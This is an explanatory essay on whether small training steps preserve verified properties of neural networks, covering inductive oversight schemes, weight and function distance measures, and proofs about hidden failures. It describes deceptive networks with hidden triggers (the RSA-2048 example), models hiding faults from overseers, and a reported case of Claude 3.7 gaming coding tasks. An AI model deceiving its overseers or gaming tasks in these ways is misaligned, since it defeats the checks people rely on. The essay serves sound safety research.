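# Small parameter updates and large functional changes in neural network training

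## The claim that small training steps preserve a checked property

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights through a long series of small changes, and some proposals for verifying AI systems rely on these changes being small. Suppose someone has checked that a network has a certain property, such as not deceiving its users. If the next training step hardly changes the weights, the property should still nearly hold. How reliable this inference is depends on how much a small change in the weights can change what the network does.

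### How training changes a network

Write w for the full list of weights and f(w, x) for the network's output on an input x. The loss, L(w), is a single number that scores how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model it is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(w), is a list as long as w itself, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight rose a little. Gradient descent moves every weight the other way:

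wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇L(wₜ)

Here t counts the steps and η is the learning rate. If a weight has a gradient entry of 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02. The learning rate is therefore a multiplier, not the size of the change. The update is the change to all the weights in one step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples. Developers of large networks mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which also rescales each weight's share of the update, but the learning rate still scales the whole update.

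A large training run takes many thousands of these steps. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Tests and audits take time, so developers run them on a few checkpoints and don't examine the thousands of versions in between.

### The argument by induction

A proof by induction shows that a statement holds for the first case, and that if it holds for any one case, it holds for the next. Inductive verification uses the same structure: an inspector checks an early checkpoint for a property, while the network is still simple enough to check, and then argues step by step that each later version keeps that property.

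OpenAI relied on a weaker form of this claim in December 2024. The *Scope of testing* section of its o1 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) covers a near-final checkpoint as well as the December 5 release. Training after the near-final checkpoint had improved how the model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI called these changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and decided that its earlier frontier testing still applied. The blogger Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the card reported results for a model substantially worse than the released one. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had already said that the tests for dangerous capabilities ran on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. This raises doubt about OpenAI's decision, because a model that follows instructions poorly may also score low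 on those tests.

The ambitious versions of this claim come from research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. They are motivated by the suspicion that some networks cannot be checked once training is finished. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger (2019) considered a deceptive network, one that appears well-behaved during training but would act differently in use. Such a network could misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The network could recognize the factors with one multiplication, but a tester would have to find them to trigger the behaviour, which is infeasible.

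Hubinger's answer was to keep training from ever arriving at a network like that. The guarantee then need not cover every possible network, only those that training could actually pass through. The overseer is an old version of the same model, one that the developers already trust, working together with a human. Suppose a newer version needs at least k further steps before it could fool this overseer. Within those k steps the overseer inspects the newer version. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, it runs a binary search over the versions in between: inspect the middle one, keep the half in which the fault entered, and repeat. With 1,000 saved versions this takes about ten inspections. The developers then go back to just before the fault and retrain in a way that avoids it. (If the fault comes and goes, the search finds one of its entrances and perhaps not the earliest.)

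A footnote explains that the network may become unacceptable at the very next step, and that k is the number of steps before it can hide this. The scheme therefore requires that the ability to deceive this particular overseer cannot develop in fewer than k steps, but it does not require good behaviour to persist.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, used the idea in a scheme with "intermittent oversight", in which a human equipped with a previous version of the model inspects the current one. The inspections must be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model may start to hide the evidence. Hubinger also pointed out that the model could become stronger than the versions it learned from, and so stronger than its overseer. Using a more recent version for oversight helps with this, but a version only slightly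 older than the model under inspection may be close to developing the same fault, and if it already has the fault, its approval provides no assurance.

In a research agenda from around 2020, Hubinger tried to state what the approach would need in order to work. The inspector would look for a warning condition that comes before deception, instead of deception itself. The candidate at the time was loss of "myopia". A myopic model picks its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. Networks that fail the check but are not yet trying to trick anyone would then form a buffer around the deceptive ones. Training must start outside the dangerous region and must not be able to cross the buffer in one step (or in N steps, if inspections come only every N steps), and each update inside the buffer must lead back out. Hubinger worried that the buffer could look solid early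 on and vanish later, because a clumsy deceiver gives itself away but a competent one might be hard to detect from the moment it turns deceptive.

### Explanations that grow with the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, has a version of the argument in which an explanation is carried from one training step to the next. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes this explanation as a formal argument for why a network behaves as it does, possibly with as many parameters as the network and far too long for a person to read. ARC hopes to find it in parallel with training. For local search, a simple form of training that tries random changes to the model and looks for ones that lower the loss, ARC conjectures that a good enough argument at step N should need a revision no larger than the change to the model to yield an argument for step N+1. ARC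 thought that a solution for local search would very plausibly extend to gradient descent, but conceded that it had neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a compelling counterexample.

ARC had a reason to doubt the simplest form of the claim. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in it may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. The explanation is then bigger than the thing it explains, so ARC instead hopes that searching for such patterns takes less computation than running the model. "Size" in this conjecture means an amount of description or search, which is different from distance in the weights. An update that changes every weight by a millionth covers a small distance but may still take a great many bits to write down.

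The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account, gives a reason from cryptography for tracking a network's structure during training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the finished code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights held an algorithm in that form, no efficient inspection of them would reveal it. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training adds it. For example, when the network learns a rule of thumb about the game of Go, the same rule goes into the "advice" for an estimator, which calculates from the weights how often the network would do something catastrophic. The researcher calls this part of the plan half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand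 a single non-trivial example.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, described the underlying bet as the claim that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and put its chances at "less than 50-50". He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. A developer who starts from an existing base model also faces a practical problem, because most of the training steps have already been taken with nobody recording anything.

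### Where the induction starts

An induction also needs a first case. *Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard*, a forum post, argues that a network near its random starting point is "a random soup of tensors" (arrays of numbers), with no features for an inspector to find and no coherent output to test. Such a network also can't help with the inspection. Some ordinary training therefore has to come first, and it must not introduce the fault. One commenter replied that a smaller or earlier model could do the first inspections, since capabilities grow smoothly and predictably with scale. Another suggested certifying only that the network is still random, or has had too little training to conceal anything sophisticated. Both replies seem reasonable for the first steps, but they leave open when the network becomes coherent enough for real inspection and whether it is still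 harmless by then.

Developers can also use the checkpoint-and-rewind procedure without claiming proof. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes audits at several points during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. If an audit finds warning signs, the developers look for the cause, for instance by testing several checkpoints, and rewind as far as necessary. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 had found the model gaming its coding tasks, and changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed this. Anthropic accepts that this approach gives up highly confident, principled arguments for safety, and that each round of detecting problems and retraining selects slightly for models whose problems the audits miss. The approach still assumes that nothing drastic happens between audits.

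### Four links

"Small steps, so small changes" packs four claims together, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. A bounded learning rate gives a small update.
2. A small update gives a small average change in the network's outputs.
3. A small average change gives a small change on every input that matters.
4. Small changes per step give a small change over a whole checkpoint interval.

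By the formula above, the length of the update is the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so a small learning rate doesn't guarantee a small update. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of length 1 gives an update of length 0.001, but a gradient of length 5,000 gives an update of length 5. Plain gradient descent doesn't prevent gradients that long. Developers can bound the update by shrinking any gradient that exceeds a chosen length, which makes the link between learning rate and update size the easiest part of the argument to secure.

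How much a short update changes a network's outputs on average depends on how sensitive the network is near its current weights, and proofs about the next step have to assume something about that sensitivity. The change also depends on the update's direction. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, so a training step may change the outputs substantially even if random changes to the weights of the same length barely affect them.

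Benchmark scores are averages, and averages hide rare cases. If the probability of a harmful reply rises by an average of 0.0001 over 10,000 test questions, it may have risen by 0.0001 on every question or from 0 to 1 on a single question. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026) that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. That variation is tolerable for comparing products, but a behavior triggered only by something like the factors of RSA-2048 would not change the score at all.

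*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a calculation showing that a clean test record is weak evidence against rare failures, even under generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that a model has the same unknown probability p of behaving acceptably each time it acts, in both testing and use, that its actions are independent, and that every value of p is equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable actions in testing, the chance of at least one unacceptable action among the next m is m/(n + m + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is therefore about one half. The chance is small only when the model acts far less often in use than in testing, but a widely used product acts far more often in use.

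Small changes from individual training steps can add up between checkpoints. Suppose an inspector finds that a network gives a harmful reply to 1% of a fixed set of questions, and the developers will tolerate 5%. If no step can raise the rate by more than 0.01 percentage points, the check guarantees that the rate stays within the limit for 400 steps. After that, the rate could exceed 5% even though no single step changed it noticeably. Each step may use up part of the margin between the measured rate and the limit, so the spacing of checkpoints determines whether a new check happens before the margin could run out. Steps may partly cancel, but training often pushes in one direction for a long time, so an inspector cannot count on cancellation.

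### Why continuity is not enough

A standard network multiplies, adds and applies continuous functions, so for any fixed input its output varies continuously with its weights. This means that for every tolerance on the output, there is some distance the weights can move without exceeding it. Continuity does not determine that distance, which may be far shorter than a training step, so a small step can still change the output by more than the tolerance.

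A toy network with one weight w and output f(w) = sin(1000w) is continuous and smooth. At w = −0.0015 its output is sin(−1.5), about −1, and at w = 0.0015 it is sin(1.5), about 1. Changing the weight by 0.003 therefore moves the output across nearly its entire range. The output is guaranteed to stay within 0.01 of its starting value, for any starting weight, only if the weight moves by no more than about 0.00001.

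Bounding the effect of a training step requires a limit on the function's rate of change, which continuity alone does not provide. This limit is a number K such that moving the weights by a distance d changes the output by at most K times d. The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. For sin(1000w) it is 1,000, so a move of 0.003 changes the output by at most 3. This bound is correct but useless, since the output can never change by more than 2. The function sin(1,000,000w) is also continuous, but its bound is a thousand times weaker.

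Real networks have no fixed K across all possible weights, because their layers multiply one another. For example, if a network has two weights a and b and outputs a·b·x, moving a by 0.003 at x = 1 changes the output by 0.003 when b is 1 and by 3 when b is 1,000. Ten further layers that each double the signal make the change 1,024 times larger. Hubinger notes in the agenda's footnotes that the buffer needs a limit on how much one step in the weights can change the network's behaviour, and that it could become very hard to secure if small steps can cause sharp jumps.

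Even a good K may not show whether a yes-or-no property survives an update. A program that always prints the more likely of two answers switches from "yes" to "no" when the probability of "yes" falls from 0.501 to 0.499. To conclude that a checked property still holds after an update, an inspector therefore needs to know how close the network was to the threshold and how fast its outputs change around the current weights in the direction of the update.

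## Measuring an update and measuring a change in behaviour

Anyone who argues that a training step was too small to matter has to measure how far the weights moved and how much the network's behaviour changed. Either can look large or small depending on the measure.

### How far one step moves the weights

Let g be the gradient on the current batch of examples and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηg from the weights, a step of length η‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Gradient clipping shrinks any g longer than a ceiling c without changing its direction, so that no step is longer than ηc:

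w ← w − η · min(1, c/‖g‖) · g

Adam handles each weight separately. It keeps a running average m of that weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages (0.9 and 0.999 are common), and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient holds steady, m equals g and √v equals the size of g, so the weight moves by η whatever the size of g. Gradients usually fluctuate, so they partly cancel in m and the weight moves less. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the typical movement per weight at about 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate for AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.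 A weight whose gradient jumps after a long quiet period can move by several times η, which is one source of Adam's instability.

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only turn vectors and Σ holds the factors, called singular values, by which the matrix stretches them. Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix, sets every nonzero singular value to 1, and steps in the resulting direction:

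W ← W − η · UVᵀ

*Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of Muon without the running average, which computes UVᵀ directly from the current batch. In practice, Muon only approximates UVᵀ, and developers still use AdamW for parameters that are not matrices. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes Muon and similar optimizers as beginning to replace AdamW in language-model training, and mentions DeepSeek-V4 as a recent large model that used Muon.

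The table gives the Euclidean length of one step for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at a learning rate of 0.001. The calculations assume steady gradients for Adam and a gradient matrix with no zero singular values for Muon.

| Rule | Gradient of length 1 | Gradient of length 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | 0.001 | 5 |
| Clipping at length 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adam | 4.1 | 4.1 |
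| Muon | 0.064 | 0.064 |

For the shorter gradient, Adam's step is about 4,000 times as long as plain gradient descent's. Developers choose different learning rates for different optimizers, so an inspector can learn little from a learning rate without knowing the optimizer. Even "Muon with a learning rate of 0.001" is ambiguous, because Muon's updates are sometimes rescaled. The developers of the Moonlight language model, for example, rescaled them to match AdamW's. The root-mean-square entry of UVᵀ for this matrix is 1/64, so matching a typical AdamW movement of 0.2 requires multiplying the update by 12.8.

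Adam's and Muon's steps also don't shrink when the gradient does. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that with optimizers like Muon, the size of the update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so developers can set it in advance. This helps an inspector who wants a guaranteed limit on the update's size. But a nearly flat loss late in training is no evidence that the steps have become small, because they shrink when developers lower the learning rate.

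### Euclidean, relative and spectral norms

The Euclidean norm of a matrix, also known as the Frobenius norm, treats the matrix as one long list of numbers. A relative norm divides the size of the change by the size of the matrix, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, since a movement of 0.01 matters more to a weight of 0.02 than to a weight of 5. But a layer uses its matrix to multiply vectors, and two changes of equal Euclidean length can have very different effects on those vectors. The spectral norm measures this effect. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, define it as

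‖A‖ₛ = max ‖Av‖ / ‖v‖ over all nonzero vectors v,

which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and equals its largest singular value.

Suppose Adam moves every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.0003, up or down. The Euclidean norm of the change is 0.0003 × 4,096, or 1.23, whatever the signs are. If the signs are random, a standard estimate for random matrices gives a spectral norm of about 0.0003 × (√4,096 + √4,096), or 0.04. If instead each entry's sign is the product of a sign for its row and a sign for its column, the change has rank one, so all of it acts along a single direction and the spectral norm is 1.23.

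For comparison, a weight matrix with random entries of standard deviation 0.02 has a Euclidean norm of about 82 and a spectral norm of about 2.6.

| | Random signs | Rank-one signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean norm of the change | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Relative to the matrix | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Spectral norm of the change | 0.04 | 1.23 |
| Relative to the matrix | 1.5% | 48% |

For an input whose entries are all +1 or −1, each output of the layer has a typical size of 0.02 × 64, or 1.28, before the update. If the input's signs match the column signs of the rank-one change, all 4,096 contributions add up and each output moves by 1.23. For an unrelated input, most contributions cancel and each output moves by about 0.02. A 1.5% change in the weights can therefore nearly double or cancel the layer's response to one input while barely affecting its response to most others.

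Real updates are closer to the rank-one case than to the random one. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of a column (how the loss depends on each of the layer's outputs) and a row (the layer's input). Plain gradient descent therefore makes a rank-one update, which stretches the direction of the input most. Larger batches average many such updates, which could raise the rank. Yang and colleagues tested this by computing updates for small image-classifying networks with layers 300 units wide. They measured the stable rank, the squared Euclidean norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and could be as high as 300 here. It stayed below 10 even for large batches. With a stable rank of 10, the change in the example above would have a spectral norm of 0.39, still ten times the random figure. The exact ratio for a large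 language model could differ, because the experiments used small image networks and the extension to Adam rests on a mathematical argument about very wide networks. A trained matrix will usually also have a larger spectral norm than a random one, which lowers the percentages. Still, the low rank helps explain why random noise of the same length is a poor test of an update's effect.

Muon spreads its step evenly over all directions, which gives it the smallest spectral norm possible for its Euclidean length.

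Yang and colleagues argue that for a network to keep learning useful internal features as it gets wider, the spectral norm of a square matrix's update should stay about the same. The individual entries of the update then shrink in inverse proportion to the width. They note that the common remark about weights hardly moving in wide networks is true only of the entries, not of the spectral norm.

### Different weights, same function

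Weight distance has another defect: it can be large when nothing has changed at all. Many networks use the ReLU function between layers, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. If someone multiplies all the weights of one layer by 10 and divides those of the next by 10, the two factors cancel and the network computes exactly the same function. (If the first layer also has biases, which are constants added to its outputs, they need the factor of 10 too.)

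Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to challenge a popular theory that networks do well on new data when training ends in a flat region of the loss. They proved that rescaling can make the sharpness of a minimum (the steepest curvature of the loss there) arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs.

A network with two weights, f(x) = b · ReLU(a·x), shows how the same change in a weight can have different effects on the output. Suppose the training set is one example, with input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(f(1) − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 fit this example perfectly, and so do a = 10, b = 0.1, which are about 9 away in parameter space. The sharpness at a fitting pair of positive weights is a² + b², so it is 2 at the first pair and about 100 at the second. A given change in b also moves the output ten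 times as far at the second pair.

Gradient descent is unlikely to make such a leap in one step, but a network's position along this line of equivalent weights affects how much its next update changes its behaviour. Dividing each layer's update by the size of that layer's weights corrects for a factor that applies to the whole layer. It doesn't correct for factors that differ between hidden neurons, which *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) describes for general ReLU networks with biases. The attention layers of language models can be rescaled in a similar way. Multiplying the query matrix by 10 and dividing the key matrix by 10 leaves their product unchanged, unless the model normalizes queries and keys.

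### Four ways to compare behaviour

The alternative is to ignore the weights and run both versions of the network on the same inputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, do this with an average output distance, the square root of

(1/N) · Σ ‖f_new(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)‖²

where the sum runs over N test inputs. They found that a few hundred inputs usually pin it down to within a few percent. Like a benchmark score, though, this average hides rare cases. Suppose an update completely changes the network's answer on one input in a million and on no others. If the outputs are probabilities, this adds at most 0.000002 to the average squared distance. An inspector would need about three million random test inputs for a 95% chance of meeting even one affected input.

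A worst-case distance is the largest change on any input, so it covers rare inputs. Testing can't compute it because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. Testing finds the largest change among the prompts tried, but the true maximum may be far higher. Proofs can give an upper bound, but it is usually much too high. A worst-case distance also gives a change on a meaningless string of characters the same weight as a change on a common question.

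For a model that outputs probabilities, researchers often use the KL divergence. If p is the old distribution over possible outputs and q the new one,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y)/q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when the distributions p and q are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. Its terms are weighted by p, so when p is the old model's distribution, outputs that model rarely gave contribute little. Suppose an update raises the probability of a harmful reply from one in a million to one in a thousand. Using natural logarithms, KL(old‖new) is only about 0.001, and KL(new‖old) is about 0.006, which is still easy to overlook. In a product that answers a million such prompts a day, the update would raise the expected daily number of harmful replies from 1 to 1,000.

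Pinsker's inequality uses the KL divergence between the old and new models to limit how much the probability of any event, such as a harmful reply, can change. The limit is √(KL/2), which is 2.2 percentage points for a KL of 0.001. It covers even events that nobody thought to test, but it is weak for rare ones. At this KL, it would allow the probability of a harmful reply to rise from one in a million to one in fifty. The limit also holds only for the prompts used to measure the KL.

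*Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang et al., 2023) treats squared output distance and KL as two cases of one quantity, the expected discrepancy between the outputs of two networks. It also describes a common way to approximate this quantity from the change in the weights. For a small weight change Δ, the average KL is roughly ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in weight space. This accounts for the direction of the update and any rescaling of the layers. However, even when computed exactly, the approximation sometimes performed poorly in the paper's experiments, in which networks learned several tasks in sequence. It should do better over a single training step, which is far shorter than a whole task, but these results are a reason not to use it between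 widely spaced checkpoints.

The last measure is the share of decisions that change, such as how often the model's top answer is different. This is often what matters, because users notice decisions, but it misses large changes that stop just short of a threshold, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.51. Changed decisions also have to be counted directly, because accuracy can hide them. If 5% of answers go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

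### Weight distance against function distance on CIFAR-10

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether weight distance can stand in for function distance. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and plotted the two distances against each other between individual updates, between epochs (full passes through the training data), and from the starting point.

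Early in training, moving the weights a given distance changed the outputs more than it did later. The ratio between weight distance and function distance became nearly constant only after the error on test images had stopped improving, at around epoch 60, even though the network was still changing. Between individual updates, the two distances were correlated late in training but less so early on, when learning was fastest. Between successive epochs, they were negatively correlated for most of the run, so the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. The weights' distance from their starting point had a clear positive relationship with function distance, but this relationship also changed during training.

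In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three networks from different random starting points on 5,000 of the pictures. The networks' weights began far apart and moved further apart, but their functions began almost identical, followed much the same path at first, and separated only late in training.

Some of this may come from batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals and so makes the function insensitive to the overall size of the weights before it. When the researchers removed it, along with weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), some trends changed, but the ratio of output change to weight movement still shifted during training. An inspector therefore can't measure this ratio once, early in a run, and rely on it afterwards. A measurement made late in the run might hold for longer, but the evidence comes from small image classifiers trained with a constant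 recipe. A new phase of training on different data could change the ratio again.

### Small changes over long outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small change has many chances to have an effect. The KL divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected KLs for its tokens, with the expectation taken over text that the old model writes. If the average is 0.001 per token, a reply of 4,000 tokens has a KL of 4. Pinsker's limit is then √2, or 141 percentage points, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 100. The limit already reaches 100 points at 2,000 tokens. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which is sharper for large divergences, gives 99 points for the 4,000-token reply, which is hardly better. To keep Pinsker's limit at 5 percentage points over 4,000 tokens, the KL per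 token would have to be about 0.00000125.

The large changes that the inequalities allow can actually occur. If each token is a coin toss, an update that raises the chance of heads from 50% to 52.2% has a KL of about 0.001 per toss, or about 4 over 4,000 tosses. The expected number of heads rises from 2,000 to about 2,089, with a standard deviation of only about 32, so the probability of getting more than 2,045 heads goes from about 8% to about 92%. A small change per token can therefore greatly change a property of the whole output, provided that the shifts all push the same way and the property depends on their sum. But a KL of 4 could also come from a new preference for "start" over "begin", which has no practical consequence. Some training methods limit the KL between versions, and what such a limit guarantees depends on whether it applies per token or per reply.

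Tasks in which every step must succeed are especially sensitive to small changes in per-step accuracy. If a model gets each step right with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step it finishes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 61% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. Conversely, an update that lowers per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99% may go unnoticed on a short test and still make the model useless for long tasks.

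The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how models behave by giving them a list of words, each with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without first reasoning in writing, fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, these models made more mistakes in later ones, so a small loss of reliability can reduce their performance more than the formula predicts. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering, and the best one tested, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps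 in a single turn.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The same arithmetic can make gradual change look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) examined reports that larger language models abruptly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with model size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly that chance to the power L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. This approximation treats tokens as independent, which the paper acknowledges they are not, but it matched the reported curves.

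"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring the same GPT-3 outputs on arithmetic problems. As model size increased, performance seemed to jump when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the score was the number of wrong digits. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

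Their evidence compares finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't settle what happens during one training run. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) comes closer because it uses checkpoints saved during training. On two multiple-choice exams, performance began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This turning point remained when answers were scored by the probability given to the correct choice instead of as right or wrong. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers under a continuous score. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which the loss itself shows sharp transitions in learning facts as model size and the mixture of training data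 vary.

So the choice of metric explains some jumps and not others. A turning point on a curve drawn through checkpoints could also reflect gradual change over the thousands of steps between them. But a jump that comes from the metric can still mean a sudden increase in danger. If an attack takes 500 correct steps, a model that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability per step goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful here because the reliability per step may have been rising visibly all along, so an inspector who tracks it could get a warning that the success rate on the whole task would not give.

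### Rounding alone can change a long answer

Comparing the outputs of two checkpoints is difficult because the same checkpoint may not give the same output twice. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition matters, and (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on how many prompts the system handles together. Rounding is coarse in BF16, a 16-bit format that many developers use to run models, because it keeps only two to three significant digits.

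Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured what this does to four models of seven or eight billion parameters. They kept the weights and prompts fixed, had the models always pick the most probable token, and ran each test on 12 hardware set-ups (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes). In theory the answers should have been identical. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the standard deviation across set-ups was 9 percentage points for accuracy on a mathematics competition and, on average, about 9,000 tokens for the length of its answer to a given problem. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1 point, although more than 90% of its answers differed in at least some of their wording between set-ups.

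The cause was near-ties between tokens. In one case the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differed, the rest of the reasoning could differ too. With FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven digits, only 2.2% of the answers on the larger test diverged, but FP32 doubles the memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, which stores the weights in 16 bits and computes in 32, kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) continues research on the problem.

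An inspector who finds that 90% of a model's long answers changed after an update may thus be seeing only the effects of rounding. Before comparing two checkpoints, the inspector should run the old one on different set-ups to see how much its answers vary when the weights haven't changed. The inspector can also feed both checkpoints the same fixed text and compare the probabilities they give for each next token. One changed word then can't alter the text that follows, so the small effect of the update is easier to separate from rounding. But the inspector also needs to let each checkpoint write freely, because fixed text doesn't show how the new checkpoint's answer would continue after its first different word.

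## What can be proved about the next step

A proof that a training step preserves a property can be based on the network's weights, but not on its current outputs alone, however many are collected. The bounds that weights give on the step's effect grow quickly with the number of layers, and for large networks they are usually too loose to use.

### What present answers can prove

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test of a model's present answers can certify its answers after one step of gradient descent. Their definitions begin with a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply, such as a question about building a bomb and a working set of instructions. A model f with weights w is O-aligned if

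f(w, x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

Now let V be a set of training examples. The model is V-robust O-aligned if it is still O-aligned after one step of gradient descent on V, for every learning rate of zero or more. The main theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions, and has two parts:

1. An O-aligned model need not be V-robust O-aligned.
2. No black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify that a model is V-robust O-aligned, even with unlimited queries.

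The examples in V can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden pairs. The proof works for whatever learning rate the developers choose, so the result doesn't depend on absurdly large rates, which would wreck any model and may make the definition look too strict.

A further theorem shows that passing every test before the step does not limit how many forbidden pairs a model can produce after it. The number can grow in proportion to the model's hidden parameters. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues say that a hidden layer of width h can hide h − 1 pairs, so a layer 4,096 units wide could hide up to 4,095 forbidden answers that all appear after the same step.

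Rescaling neighbouring layers changes the weights without changing the outputs, and the proofs use a more general version of this rescaling. Two layers with nothing between them compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A leaves every output the same, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. But the gradient of each matrix depends on the other matrix, so the next training step has a different effect. Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that the network gives a forbidden answer after this step.

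### Two networks that no test can tell apart

A network with six weights is enough to show how this works. Let f(x) = W₂W₁x, where x is a pair of numbers and W₂ = (0, 1). Consider two versions of W₁:

- In the plain network, W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- In the skewed network, W₁ has rows (1, −1000) and (0, 1).

Multiplying by W₂ picks out the bottom row of W₁, which is (0, 1) in both networks. Both networks therefore output the second number in x, so no set of inputs can distinguish them.

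Now train each network for one step on the input (1, 0) with target −1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a loss of half the squared error. Both networks output 0, so the error e is 0 − (−1) = 1. The gradients are

∇W₁ = e · W₂ᵀxᵀ and ∇W₂ = e · (W₁x)ᵀ.

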